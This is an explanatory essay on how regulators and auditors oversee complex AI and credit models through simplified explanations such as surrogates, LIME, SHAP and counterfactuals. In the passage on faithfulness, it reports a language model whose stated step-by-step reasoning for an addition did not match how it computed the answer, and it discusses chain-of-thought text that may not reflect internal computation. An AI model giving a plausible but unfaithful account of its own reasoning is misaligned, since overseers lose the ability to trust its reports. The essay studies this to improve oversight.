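# Overseeing complex AI models through simplified explanations

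## What a simplified explanation gives an overseer

A simplified explanation of an AI model describes the model's behaviour but is much smaller than the model and leaves some of that behaviour out. It may be a short list of weighted factors, a small stand-in model, a diagram of a few internal parts, or a language model's stated reasons for its own answer. Regulators, auditors, employers and ordinary users rely on these explanations to judge models they cannot read in full. The research field that produces them is called explainable AI or interpretability.

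Consumer credit is a typical case. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) built a credit score from over 500 inputs, using the records of more than 200,000 borrowers and a method that combines many small decision trees. A regulator may worry that such a score puts minority applicants at a disadvantage, or that it understates how many borrowers will default in a recession. The regulator can't settle either worry by reading the model, because nobody can follow how 500 inputs combine across the trees. Examiners from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that some auto lenders used models with more than a thousand inputs (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025). The number of inputs made it hard for these lenders to monitor whether any of them, alone or in combination, stood in for race, sex or another trait on which lenders may not discriminate.

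Someone who asks a large language model a medical question sees the answer with a few sentences of reasons, or with a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that the model writes before it answers. They don't see how the model produced that text using billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many researchers nevertheless treat the written reasoning as showing how the model computed its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. Of these, 21.7% based their method or safety case on the assumption that the text reflects what the model does internally. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

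In both cases, an overseer must judge or constrain a model without inspecting all of it, and a provider, whose aims may differ from the overseer's, builds or runs the model. Economists call the overseer the principal and the provider the agent. The lender wants a score that predicts repayment on average, while the regulator may care more about a bad year or about gaps between groups.

### Three options for the overseer

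An overseer who tries to inspect a whole model may face two obstacles, which Rudin (2018) separates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The model may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Secrecy is common, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators revised in April 2026, acknowledges that a bank that buys a model may never receive its code, data or methodology. Disclosure would do little to make a complex model easier to understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites research that puts the limit of human understanding at about seven rules. It adds that even when a developer publishes all of a language model's parameters, outsiders still find it hard to assess how the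 model will behave.

A second option is to allow only models that are simple enough to read. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for it. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The smaller model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error.

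Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Her case rests on the empirical claim that complex methods seldom predict much better than readable ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. The claim is weakest for language models, since nobody has a readable model that does the same work. It is also disputable in lending, where Blattner and colleagues found that a complex score with well-chosen explanations served both lender and regulator better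 than a regression on a few variables. Rudin's rule would still allow that score, because it applies only where the readable model performs as well.

The remaining option is to allow the complex model and ask for a simplified explanation of it. Supervisors are already considering this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which insurers could use only simple systems, or could deploy complex ones provided they also use explanation tools. Where the tools fall short and the risks are high, the guidance favours simpler models.

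Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so the overseer would not need the original. Any real explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the overseer does not know which tenth. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree that every explanation loses information, but they conclude that a single counterexample therefore proves little and that researchers should ask how good an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also warn against assuming that a readable explanation is accurate. Researchers once regarded attention weights, which show how strongly a language model links one word to another, as self-explanatory, but later work cast doubt on that.

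### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Most explanations identify the inputs, concepts or internal parts that have a large effect on the output. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Regulators and model validators mostly need global explanations, and a customer who was refused a loan needs a local one.

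Three words describe how good an explanation is, and writers often run them together.

- Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If a small rule list makes the same decision as the model for 90 applicants in 100, its fidelity on those applicants is 90%.
- Faithfulness is whether the explanation names the factors that in fact produced the output. Barez and colleagues give a demanding version, in which the explanation must cover every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate. One of their tests is to replace a stated step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was not doing the work.
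- Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

A model can give a plausible but unfaithful explanation even of simple addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the path from prompt to answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a lookup table, with an internal feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so a user who checked the explanation against the answer would find nothing wrong.

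An explanation can also predict a model's outputs accurately while misdescribing how the model computes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that this does not follow, because age and criminal history both correlate with race and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. A linear model that includes race could therefore track the scores closely even if COMPAS does not use race. She would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of the actual computation. COMPAS may still score racial groups differently, and that may be reason enough to object to it, but a lawyer could not use the fitted model to show a judge that COMPAS had counted the defendant's race.

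Jacovi and Goldberg see confusing plausibility with faithfulness as most dangerous in court. A judge who believes that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning will act on it, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't establish that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. How to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

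### What the overseer wants done

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately working to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring it and intervening when they see cause. They say explanations may be a prerequisite for oversight. How good an explanation has to be depends on which of several tasks the overseer is doing.

- Approve a model before use. US banks generally validate a model before they first rely on it. The Federal Reserve guidance treats measures of interpretability as one way to judge whether a design is sound, and comparison with other models as another. It leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope.
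- Constrain a model. A regulator may set conditions on what the explanation shows, for instance on how much weight a score gives to a past default, and leave the provider free in everything else.
- Detect a fault. Rudin recounts how the developers of a medical image model discovered that it was picking up the word "portable" on x-rays, a mark of the equipment and not of the patient's condition. A list of key drivers can expose a mistake of this kind if the stray input is on the list.
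- Contest one decision. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, one of several legal duties to explain. CFPB examiners found that auto lenders had not validated that their methods for picking those reasons produced accurate results.
- Predict behaviour in new cases. Researchers measure this directly by giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to guess the model's output. The better they do, the higher the explanation's simulatability.

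An explanation can be useful for one of these purposes and not for another. A stand-in model that matches the original's outputs but relies on the wrong inputs may predict well, at least while new cases resemble old ones, but it would mislead a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. An unfaithful explanation can even help users detect faults. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works.

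Different people also do these jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report, from the slower work of developers who watch performance across many cases and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. The radiologist needs an explanation of one image within minutes, while a developer deciding whether to retrain the system needs to know how it behaves across thousands of images.

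### A two-input example

A model with only two inputs is small enough to read in full, so we can see exactly what an explanation of it leaves out. This example follows one by Blattner and colleagues, but the scores are invented for illustration. A lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from two facts. The first, x1, equals 1 for the 50% of applicants with no past default. The second, x2, equals 1 for the 30% who have a home-equity credit line, which lets them borrow against their house as needed. The two facts are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

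| | No credit line (x2 = 0) | Credit line (x2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Past default (x1 = 0) | 0.5 (35% of applicants) | 0.6 (15%) |
| No past default (x1 = 1) | 0.8 (35%) | 0.7 (15%) |

The whole model fits in one formula:

score = 0.5 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.2·x1·x2

The last term makes the model hard to summarise. A credit line raises the score of an applicant with a past default from 0.5 to 0.6, and lowers the score of an applicant without one from 0.8 to 0.7. Half of all applicants have a past default, so the average score is 0.65 with or without a credit line. A list of average effects would therefore give the credit line an effect of zero, even though it changes the score of every applicant who has one.

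## Fitting a simple model to a complex one

The lender's model has only four possible scores, so anyone can work out its average effects by hand. For a model with 500 inputs, an overseer can run the model on many cases and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results. This requires only the complex model's outputs, so an outsider can do it without seeing the code or parameters.

### Global surrogates

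A global surrogate describes the complex model over a whole population of inputs. Building one takes four steps.

1. Collect a set of inputs, such as last year's loan applications, or generate artificial ones.
2. Run the complex model on every input and record its outputs.
3. Fit a linear formula, a small decision tree or another simple model to those outputs. This step ignores whether the borrowers repaid and treats the complex model's score as the right answer.
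4. Run both models on inputs that played no part in step 3 and measure how closely they agree. The result is the surrogate's fidelity.

In step 3, the analyst looks for the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

D(f, g) + λ · size(g)

Here f is the complex model and D is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. Size can mean the number of terms in a formula or splits in a tree, and λ sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up to remove one more term or split. Some methods set a maximum size instead of using λ.

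Finding the best small model is hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that the usual ways of growing trees and producing local explanations are heuristics, which may miss the best answer. Low fidelity can therefore result from a poor search, and a better surrogate of the same size may exist. For linear formulas, exact solvers can now find the best small set of inputs among hundreds or thousands of candidates.

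*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early version of the method. Its algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network. It always extends the branch where fidelity to the network could improve most, which it finds by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by how often the tree disagrees with the network there. Ordinary decision trees have little data in their lower branches, so TREPAN generates new inputs that belong in the branch and has the network classify them, which ensures that every split is based on at least 1,000 cases.

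Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 splits. On four datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of held-out cases. They were also more accurate than trees that standard methods grew directly from the data. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a standard tree 71.0%.

TREPAN can query the network as often as it needs to, but outside auditors often have only a file of past cases and their scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents an audit for that situation. It fits one readable model to the scores and another of the same type to the actual outcomes, such as whether each borrower defaulted. Both are additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs. The auditor can then subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's to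 see where the scores overstate the risk associated with that input.

The method worked well on scores whose contents Tan and colleagues already knew. One was a published formula for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds three points for one circumstance and one point for each of two others. The surrogate recovered those weights and put zero on every other input. The Chicago police department released 16 facts about each person but said its risk score used only eight. The surrogate showed effects for those eight and none for the rest, which included race and sex.

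COMPAS was much harder to imitate. Linear models, additive models and large ensembles of trees all had a typical error of about two points on its ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that ProPublica's data lacked something COMPAS uses. If so, the model of the scores and the model of the outcomes should make large errors on the same people. They did, to a small but measurable degree. The surrogate gave Black defendants higher risk scores than their outcomes justified. That finding is open to Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis, because a surrogate that lacks one of the model's real inputs may attribute that input's effect to race.

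### A surrogate for the lender's model

Suppose the overseer fits a linear surrogate to the lender's scores using only x1, the input for past defaults. The best fit predicts each group's average. Applicants with a past default average 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and those without one average 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77. This gives

surrogate = 0.53 + 0.24·x1

A common measure of fidelity for numerical scores is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the average score, and negative for one that does worse. The surrogate is off by 0.03 for the 70% of applicants without a credit line and by 0.07 for the 30% with one, so its mean squared error is 0.0021. The variance of the lender's scores is 0.0165, so R² is 1 − 0.0021/0.0165, or 87%.

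The overseer might add the credit line, x2, to see whether it matters. Its slope is exactly zero and R² stays at 87%, because its opposite effects on the two halves of the population cancel out. A high-fidelity surrogate can therefore miss the credit line, just as a list of average effects does.

Statisticians know this problem from fitting one model to a mixed population. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) call one form of it "phantom populations", where the fitted model describes an average case that doesn't exist, such as an applicant to this lender whose credit line has no effect.

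### LIME, the local version

A surrogate for a single decision only has to match the model near that case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one applicant's score, LIME generates thousands of altered versions of the application, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of inputs, ten in most of the original experiments. The altered versions leave out words when the input is text and grey out patches when it is an image.

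The objective is the same as for a global surrogate, except that each squared difference is multiplied by exp(−d²/σ²). Here d is the distance between the altered version and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values (covered in the next section), solves a very similar fitting problem with different weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words to classify any one book or DVD review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) later proved that when LIME explains a linear model of tabular data, its coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and inputs that the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. They found misleading artefacts in LIME's explanations of models built from decision trees. Many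 credit models are of this type, including the one that Blattner and colleagues built.

The user of LIME makes several choices, and each can change the explanation.

The width of the neighbourhood matters most in the lender example. An applicant with no past default and no credit line has a score of 0.8, and opening a credit line would lower it by 0.1. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME would give the credit line a slope of −0.1. A wider one includes more people with past defaults, for whom a credit line raises the score, so the slope shrinks towards zero. If LIME sampled the two facts at their population rates and used its default width, the slope would be about −0.02. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that some widths can reduce a coefficient to zero.

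The user also chooses the units of the explanation. By default, LIME divides each numerical input into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. Two applicants whose inputs all fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, but a small change that moves an applicant across a boundary can produce a completely different one. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that dividing the data into ranges before sampling makes the altered cases resemble the whole population more than the applicant's neighbourhood, and that the nearness weights only partly offset this. Some behaviour can't be expressed in the chosen units. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, no set of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as retro.

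Because LIME draws its altered cases at random, two runs on one applicant can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this as a source of uncertainty that users tend to overlook. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the coefficients approach fixed values as the sample grows, so taking more samples is an easy remedy. More samples don't help if the width or the ranges were a poor choice, because the coefficients then approach the wrong values.

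Finally, the simple model does not have to be linear. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared three kinds of local surrogate on neural networks of increasing depth. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. Ordinary decision trees remained faithful until the networks had two or three layers, and a more flexible tree kept a high R² throughout. Researchers have proposed many other modifications to LIME, and a survey, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), helps users choose among them.

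### The inputs behind a fidelity figure

A fidelity figure measures how closely two models agree on a particular set of inputs. The lender's model and its one-input surrogate, for example, agree much more closely for some groups of applicants than for others.

| Applicants used to measure fidelity | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 87% |
| Those without a credit line | 96% |
| Those with a credit line | −96% |
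| Those with no past default | 0% |

For applicants with a credit line, the overseer would do better guessing 0.65 every time than using the surrogate. The surrogate gives 0.77 to every applicant with no past default, so it can't explain the differences between them. The mix of applicants also affects the fitted slopes. A two-input surrogate would give the credit line a slope of −0.06 if 80% of applicants had no past default, but +0.06 if only 20% had none. Two regulators who fit surrogates to the same model in different regions could therefore disagree about whether a credit line helps or hurts.

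Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar drop with real data. He trained a neural network to predict California house prices using the middle 80% of areas by income, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 in that middle range and about the same in the richest tenth, but only 0.289 in the poorest tenth. A lender that tested its surrogate only on typical customers would miss a drop like this.

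The figure can also be lower near the case that a local surrogate is supposed to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points on a plane and picked 50 points where the network gave both classes almost equal probability. For each point, he fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random variations and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the test cases fell that close, so they hardly affected the average. At the chosen points, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average.

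Raw differences like these are hard to judge without something to compare them with. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with a model that approves 95% of applicants 95% of the time, yet it explains nothing. Burger therefore proposes a measure called Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate g with a stated reference r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the complex model perfectly, and 0 means it is no closer to that model than the reference is. Burger's reference was the model's average output in the neighbourhood, so skill over the whole neighbourhood is nearly the same as R². The surrogates scored 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 near the chosen points. An overseer can pick a more demanding reference. For example, the surrogate that adds the credit line has a skill of zero when the reference is the one-input surrogate for the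 lender's model.

Burger fitted these surrogates without LIME's nearness weights, which are meant to improve the match close to the case. In another experiment, he used LIME itself, with six facts from US census records and a model made of 100 decision trees. With its own sampling method, LIME was off by an average of 0.09 for the person whose case it was explaining. When Burger drew the samples from similar people in the data instead, the average error fell to 0.04.

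Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. Outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of most commercial models, so they may study an open model and hope their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no reading questions. They compared how strongly each model favoured yes over no, and how much that preference shifted when they deleted one sentence of the prompt. For the median pair of models, one model's preferences explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the figure for the shifts was 45%. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences.

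As with the lender's applicants, much of the overall agreement on answers came from telling two large groups of questions apart. Across all questions, the preferences of a small Llama model explained 66% of the variation in GPT-4o's. Among questions with the same correct answer, they explained 42% or less. Outsiders can't run this check on every model. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither gives users the probabilities the check requires.

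### Unrealistic inputs and unstable rankings

Surrogates can also go wrong because the artificial inputs are unrealistic. LIME draws each input separately, so it can pair a high income with a job that never pays that much. The complex model still returns a score for such a person, and the surrogate learns from it. Some samples are impossible rather than just rare. Burger took five numerical facts from the census records and added random noise to them, as some samplers do. About 73% of the resulting people broke a physical limit, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. Most real people have zero for both, and noise pushes each below zero half the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between inputs did no better. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible people.

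Noise that preserves correlations produces fewer rare combinations. For two measurements of tumour size that almost determine each other, independent noise produced unusual pairs 66% of the time, and correlated noise 12%. LIME's own sampler rarely produced impossible combinations of the six census facts, because most of those facts were categories such as occupation. Even so, an anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's samples, compared with 10% of real records.

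The ranking of inputs may change even when fidelity doesn't. Burger compared explanations for 250 people under different sampling methods. Drawing a fresh sample by the same method changed the top-ranked input for 8% of them. Shuffling values between similar people changed it for 16% to 20%, yet the surrogates' error on real neighbours barely changed. Switching to LIME's sampler changed the top input for 90% and raised the error. Burger notes that LIME's sampler differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

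He recommends three separate diagnostics for any local surrogate: its fidelity on a stated set of inputs, the realism of the samples used to fit it, and the sensitivity of its coefficients to how the analyst drew those samples. He advises against combining them into a single grade and doesn't propose a universal passing score. If a provider reports only fidelity, the overseer can't tell whether the top-ranked input would still rank first in a second run.

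### Size against fidelity

A larger surrogate can usually match the model more closely, but it is harder to read. For the lender's model, a tree with one split, on past defaults, has an R² of 87%. A tree with three splits reaches 100%, but it is the original model drawn as a tree. When a model has hundreds of inputs, the overseer has to stop well short of an exact copy.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity on 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms had an average R² of 0.959. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that could only query the stroke models, wrote surrogates about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms, and their average R² was 0.976, less than two percentage points higher. Both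 kinds of surrogate are far longer than the roughly seven rules that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give as the limit of human understanding, although a computer could still use them to search for problems.

How much an extra term helps depends on the model being explained. Tan and colleagues found that a linear surrogate for Lending Club's loan ratings had a typical error of 3.27 points on a 35-point scale. Giving each input its own curve cut this to 2.60, and adding terms for pairs of inputs reduced it slightly further, to 2.52. If only average error mattered, an overseer could reasonably stop at the separate curves. But an overseer who always stopped there would miss the only surprising behaviour in the lender's model, which depends on two inputs together.

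### How good a surrogate has to be

Fidelity on held-out cases is close to a direct test of how well the simple model predicts the complex model's outputs, as long as new cases come from the same population. An average error of a few points may be harmless to an insurer that wants to forecast how many applicants the complex model will accept. If the population changes, someone has to measure fidelity again.

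Approving a model is more demanding, because a surrogate can match the model closely and still miss what makes it accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network on medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate with an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression on the same data had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67. A validator who judged the network's accuracy from the surrogate would have wrongly rated it below the ordinary regression. Validators should test accuracy on the model itself and use the surrogate to see which inputs drive the scores. They also need fidelity figures for the groups and conditions that concern them, such as borrowers in a recession.

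Conditions on a surrogate's coefficients constrain the provider only to the extent that the surrogate captures the behaviour at issue. For example, a rule that credit lines must have no average effect would not change the lender's model. Regulators can take this into account when choosing the surrogate, as a later section explains.

Even a rough surrogate can help an overseer find faults, because the overseer can check each lead on the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Its accuracy was 57% on web pages about the same subjects. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models, for instance by lowering the predicted risk for a small group of patients.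 GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts using only queries to the model, but 60% of its reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. High fidelity would not have ruled out the planted flaws. The analyst's surrogate had an R² of at least 0.90 on every model, even though it had almost no terms for combinations of inputs and so could capture a mistreated subgroup only roughly.

Contesting a single decision needs the most precision, but surrogates tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where applicants who narrowly miss a cut-off sit. Burger's surrogates were off by 0.19 at points like these. Someone who can run the model can do better by changing one fact and looking at the new score. For the applicant with no past default and no credit line, adding the credit line lowers the model's score from 0.8 to 0.7, but the global surrogate gives 0.77 in both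 cases.

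## Dividing a decision among its inputs

Changing one fact and rerunning the model is also the simplest way to produce an attribution, a measure of how much one input contributed to one output. The analyst removes an input, records how much the output changes, and restores the input before moving to the next. Few scoring models can run with a blank field, so "removing" an input usually means replacing its value with a reference value or with values drawn from other people.

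Measuring each input's contribution by removing it alone works badly when inputs interact. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady salary or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, removing either one leaves the approval in place, so each gets an attribution of zero, even though together they are the whole reason for the approval.

The two-input lender's model has a milder form of the problem. The applicant with no past default and a credit line scores 0.7, which is 0.05 above the average of 0.65. Without knowing about the credit line, an analyst would expect 0.77, so the credit line seems to contribute −0.07. Without knowing about the clean record, the analyst would expect 0.65, so the record seems to contribute +0.05. The two contributions add up to −0.02, but the difference to explain is +0.05.

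### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is already on the team. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this rule as the basis for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now one of the most popular explanation tools. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, so the inputs' shares add up to that difference.

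The analyst starts from the average score, as if knowing nothing about the applicant, and reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected score when it appears. That change depends on which inputs came earlier, so the analyst repeats the process for every possible order and averages the results. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

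The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when the analyst knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

With two inputs there are only two orders. For the applicant with no past default and a credit line, the calculation is:

| Order | Change from x1 (no past default) | Change from x2 (credit line) |
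|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 0.65 to 0.77: +0.12 | 0.77 to 0.70: −0.07 |
| x2 first | 0.65 to 0.70: +0.05 | 0.65 to 0.65: 0 |
| Average | +0.085 | −0.035 |

The two averages add up to +0.05, as they should. For an applicant with a past default and a credit line, whose score is 0.6, the same steps give −0.085 for the past default and +0.035 for the credit line. These local explanations show the credit line's opposite effects.

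The effects cancel out again if the overseer averages the credit line's attributions over all applicants, so analysts usually rank inputs by the average size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. On that measure the credit line scores 0.021 and the past-default record 0.12. The overseer can now see that the credit line matters, but not that it helps some applicants and hurts others. A plot of the individual attributions would show both.

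Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has settled how to compute v, Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties:

- Local accuracy. The attributions and the average output add up to the model's output for the case.
- Missingness. An input that is absent from the case, such as a word that doesn't appear in a text, gets zero.
- Consistency. If the model changes so that an input adds more than before, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

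The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so nobody can compute Shapley values exactly for an arbitrary model with 500 inputs, and SHAP software estimates them instead. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula to altered cases as LIME does, but gives the most weight to cases that keep nearly all of the original inputs or almost none. Lundberg and Lee showed that with these weights the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

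### The reference case

SHAP normally compares a case with the average of a population, but the same formula works with a single reference person. For the applicant with no past default and a credit line, the choice of reference completely changes the credit line's attribution.

| Reference | Reference score | No past default | Credit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 0.65 | +0.085 | −0.035 |
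| Past default, no credit line | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0 |
| No past default, no credit line | 0.80 | 0 | −0.10 |

Every row follows Shapley's rule exactly. When the reference person has a past default and no credit line, the credit line adds 0.1 if the analyst reveals it first and subtracts 0.1 if last, so its attribution is zero. A lender that wanted to play down the credit line could choose that reference. An applicant who wants to know why someone with an equally clean record got a better score needs the last row.

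Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on choices such as the reference, how to represent a missing input, and which altered cases count as nearby. Their survey ends with a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices alongside the results.

### Correlated inputs

To compute v(S), the analyst must fill in values for the inputs outside S. Independent averaging draws these values from the whole population, while conditional averaging draws them only from people who share the known values. The two methods agree when the inputs are independent, as they are in the lender example, but in real credit data, income, debt and loan size tend to be correlated.

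*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between independent and conditional averaging with a model that returns x1 and ignores x2. The two inputs always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, independent averaging gives x1 an attribution of 0.5 and x2 zero. Conditional averaging gives each 0.25, because knowing x2 is enough to determine x1.

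Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent averaging is right. They argue that to find out what a model uses, one should imagine setting some of its inputs and leaving the rest as they are in the population. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditional averaging and treated independence as a convenient approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, therefore tried to improve the approximation, warning that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even of a linear model. Janzing and colleagues consider such improvements a mistake because they regard independent averaging as the correct quantity, so better estimates of the conditional average can't settle the dispute.

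Both choices have practical drawbacks. Independent averaging, like LIME, can create unrealistic combinations of inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates that some of these combinations fall in regions with little or no training data, where the model has to extrapolate. Conditional averaging avoids this, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it requires an additional model of how the inputs relate to each other, which may be wrong.

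Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional averaging should depend on the purpose. In a test on Lending Club loans, they ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value, then reset the inputs to their averages one by one in ranked order. The ranking from independent averaging reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost inevitable because, in a linear model like theirs, an input's independent Shapley value equals the change from resetting it to the average. Conditional averaging did better in a second test, on gene activity in leukaemia patients, where the aim was to learn about the genes rather than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

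A regulator looking for discrimination may want both independent and conditional averaging. Suppose a lender's score leaves out race but uses postcode, and the two are correlated. Independent averaging gives race an attribution of zero, and the lender can truthfully report that. Conditional averaging gives race a nonzero attribution, which may alert the regulator to a proxy. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in US health survey data, where body mass index received a nonzero attribution for predictions from a model that did not include it. They add that simpler checks of correlation can also find proxies. A refused applicant needs independent averaging, because changing an input that the model does not use would not help them.

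### Counterfactuals and anchors

Attributions divide a score among the inputs, but they don't show what would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 0.75. The only applicants who qualify are those with no past default and no credit line, who score 0.8.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would lead to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. In the lender example, the applicant with a credit line and no past default could pass by closing the credit line.

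The applicant with both a past default and a credit line would need to change both facts. The counterfactual includes closing the credit line even though the credit line's Shapley value is +0.035. Both results are correct because the credit line raises this applicant's score from 0.5 to 0.6, but no one with a credit line reaches 0.75.

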